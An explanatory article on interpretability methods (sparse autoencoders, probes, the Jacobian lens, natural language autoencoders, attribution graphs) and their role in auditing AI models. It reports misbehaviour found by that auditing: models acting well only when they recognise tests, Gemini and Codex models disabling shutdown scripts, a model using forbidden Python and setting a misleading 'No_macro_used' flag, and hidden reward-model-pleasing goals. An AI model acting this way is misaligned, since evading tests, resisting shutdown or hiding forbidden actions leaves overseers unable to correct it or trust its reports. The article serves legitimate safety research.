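The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then gave them lower priority. During the first half of the year, it mainly measured how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activations with a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could tell what a smaller error meant for someone using an SAE.

The team learned more from what it calls proxy tasks, which have an objective result and stand in for a goal nobody can measure yet, such as detecting deception in a future model. In one task, a classifier built from a few interpretable SAE features generally did no better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, though it plausibly should have, by relying on the right concept. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. Nanda and colleagues mention one counterexample, a study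 in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, but even there the SAE was the worse method when the data were only in English.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that how well sparse autoencoders work depends on what the researcher knows at the start. They are good at suggesting explanations for behaviour that nobody understands, but linear probes and steering vectors do better when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

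The team reports that transcoders have similar strengths and weaknesses, so the results are also relevant to circuit tracing. But detecting a concept and removing knowledge do not require knowing how features interact. The poor results are therefore evidence against using features as detectors or controls, and provide little evidence about the edges of a graph.

Nanda and colleagues' main example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference while the model ran made it less inclined to treat the situation as a test, and misaligned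 behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. The method needs only a few prompts, and SAE features did not outperform it.

The 8 per cent figure may be confounded. If the subtracted vector contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it would have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think researchers should check for it. Steering alone cannot show whether it did, because steering measures the vector's total effect and not the routes by which the vector acts.

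In another example, the team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro without examining its internals. They gave the model a series of mathematics problems in a command-line environment and told it that it would be shut down after requesting the next problem. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, since it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

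This took little effort to answer a question that seems to need a graph. The answer does not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clarified instruction. The approach also depends on trustworthy written reasoning, which developers report is becoming less dependable.

Nanda and colleagues recommend spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything complicated. For a researcher who already has cross-layer transcoders and can easily generate graphs, they write, "this should be a standard tool". But they object to the investment needed to reach that point, and to the hope of understanding a network almost completely. In their view, interpretability has succeeded by finding the prominent, legible structure in models and has made little progress on the many messy heuristics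 that also affect performance.

One reader of the post disagreed with this reasoning, replying that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that it is nearly impossible to predict how a breakthrough will be useful. The DeepMind researchers disagree among themselves about how much undirected work the field needs, but they expect plenty of it to happen anyway because researchers enjoy it. They acknowledge that Lindsey's team has been unusually successful with a more exploratory approach, in which objective tasks mostly serve as a final check.

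### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Feature inspection serves the first part of that aim, and circuit tracing serves the second. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

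Written reasoning may show less of what newer models compute. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey wants tools that can monitor the activations directly, and a monitor has to run on far more text than anyone could trace with graphs.

The other pressure comes from incidents in which Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic has to explain such cases to the public. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. A tool that reads out concepts can help with the first question. The second is about causes, and an attribution graph is one way to approach it. Graphs therefore remain useful under the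 new priorities, although a complete wiring diagram is no longer the assumed goal.

### The Jacobian lens

Two newer tools read intermediate concepts from a model without drawing edges. One is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It lists the words that an internal vector makes the model more likely to write, either next or later in the text.

The older lens used in the study of two-step questions assumes that a middle layer represents concepts along the same directions as the last layer, which is reasonable for late layers but fails for earlier ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) corrects for the difference with one matrix for each layer:

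J̄ₗ = E[∂x_final(t′) / ∂xₗ(t)]

xₗ(t) is the residual stream at layer l and token position t, and x_final(t′) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative describes how a small change in xₗ(t) alters x_final(t′). E averages over pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read a vector, researchers multiply it by J̄ₗ, normalise the result and apply the unembedding matrix, as with the older lens.

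Averaging a direction's effects over many texts separates what the direction represents from how the model uses it on one prompt. Suppose the direction for "spider" raises the logit for "8" by 5 in the one text out of a hundred that asks about legs, and raises the logit for "spider" by 1 in forty of the hundred. The average effects are 0.05 and 0.4, so the lens associates the direction with "spider". An attribution graph instead keeps the effects that are specific to one prompt.

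On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" lens directions in the residual stream. If a vector contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

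The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping the unspoken step for a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the new step became the most likely in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The Dallas experiment needed a transcoder, a graph and hand-made groups of features to produce five such swaps. It also set features to several times their normal activation, while the lens only exchanges amounts already present.

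Swapping the intermediate concept could also change the answer directly, if the "spider" direction already contained some of the direction for "8". In that case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which supports the view that the model finds the animal first and then the number of legs.

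The lens also reproduced the planning result without a graph. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already listed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so here too the planned word affected an earlier word, changing "coming" to "morning".

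### What the lens misses

A word can appear on the lens's list without affecting the model's output. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was on the list in every condition, so the list alone couldn't show which outputs depended on it. Lists of active features have the same limitation, and here too the researchers needed an intervention to find out.

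A word's absence from the lens also doesn't mean that the model lacks the information. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of a fixed width and break them at about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this, and swapping one number's direction for another's left the line breaks unchanged. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked for the length of a line. The model then answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

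According to the paper, the lens captures a small set of concepts that the model can report and reason with, but much of the model's routine processing happens outside this set. These concepts account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. An attribution graph is not restricted to reportable concepts, although it has error nodes.

The basic lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can name. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it listed the intermediate results 21 and 42, then the answer 49, in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. But no single token names the lookup feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A lens might list "95" for 36 + 59, but it would be hard to recognise the separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size from a list of words.

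In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced the J++ lens, an improved version, in *Circuits Updates*. Some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average, so the new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a matrix for each cluster and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so the lens is no harder to use. It also uses a different rule for running the calculation backwards and filters out spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the original, but they describe the work as preliminary and give no figures.

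In audits, the lens has the advantage that researchers don't have to choose its words beforehand. It listed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to satisfy the biases of reward models, much like the Haiku version with the hidden goal. In alignment tests, it sometimes listed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these concepts revealed hidden malicious behaviour. This resembles the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment, but the lens can also help researchers choose which concept to remove.

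### Natural language autoencoders

According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) that put Claude Opus 4.6's planned "rabbit" into words consists of a verbaliser, which turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the reconstructed activation match the original.

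This method resembles an SAE, but it produces a paragraph of English instead of a list of active features. Researchers do not have to label features, but training rewards the text for helping the reconstructor, not directly for being true. When Anthropic checked the explanations, they were right about general topics around 64 per cent of the time and about specific quotations or numbers only 24 per cent of the time.

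The best evidence for the method comes from a case researchers could check independently. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to users who had written in English. The NLA's text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker early in the prompt. The researchers guessed, without needing a graph, that the problem came from training data that paired English prompts with replies in other languages, and they later confirmed that such data existed.

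The method also detected suspicions that Opus 4.6 had not written down. In a blackmail test, the model refused and gave ethical reasons, while the NLA described the scenario as constructed to manipulate the model. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA indicated that the model recognised the test more than 5 per cent of the time. In most of them, the model's own text almost never mentioned this.

In another case, the instructions forbade Claude Mythos Preview to use macros or Python scripts, but it used Python anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's text included the phrase "possibly to cheat detection". The variable looks suspicious, but these texts are so often wrong that a few phrases cannot establish a motive. The Decoder nonetheless treats the evidence as proof that the model meant to deceive whoever was checking.

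In the most demanding test, auditing agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained badly. The underlying cause was again a tendency to please the reward model. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data identified this cause in 12 per cent of runs, while agents that could only talk to the model or use SAE tools essentially never did. The NLA helped, but the agents using it still failed so often that finding no hidden goal would not show that a model has none.

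SAEs succeeded in the earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues, but the researchers there could search a dataset that included suspicious documents, which these agents could not do. SAE features may be much more useful when an auditor has training data to compare them with.

### Questions that still need connections

The lens and the NLA both describe what a model represents at one point in its computation. A researcher can also intervene on a represented concept to find out whether it affects the answer. Neither tool identifies what produced the concept or the steps through which it affects the answer.

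In the hinted cosine problem, a lens might list "4", "5" and "8" but would not show the division that connected them. In the Dallas example, researchers could find "Texas" with a lens and a swap, but not the shortcut that bypassed it. A readout of the Michael Jordan question would give little indication that recognising his name had suppressed a refusal.

| Tool | Cost | Coverage | Type of answer |
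|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or steering vector | Low: a set of examples, sometimes only a pair of prompts | One concept, chosen in advance | Whether the concept is present, or what changes when it is altered |
| SAE features | Training once for each place in the model, then labelling | Many concepts, including unexpected ones | A list of active features |
| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer from 1,000 prompts, then almost nothing per reading | Mainly reportable concepts with a one-token name | A ranked list of words |
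| Natural language autoencoder | High: training two parts, then generating text for every reading | Anything expressible in words, at one layer | A description that may contain invented details |
| Attribution graph | Very high: transcoders for every layer, then up to hours of labelling per graph | One output token, with attention patterns fixed | Which tokens and features influenced the output, and through which others |

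The work needed to build a graph depends on whether transcoders already exist for the model. Someone studying Gemma 2 can download them and build a graph in the time it takes to collect good examples for a probe. For a new commercial model, they would first have to train the transcoders, whereas a Jacobian lens needs no training.

Researchers can also combine the tools. A graph covers a single token, so the hardest decision in a long transcript may be which token to trace. A lens takes little compute, so researchers can run it at every position, and it may reveal where a word such as "fake" or "trick" first appears. If a swap shows that the concept changes what the model does next, a graph of that step could trace the concept back to the part of the prompt that triggered it.
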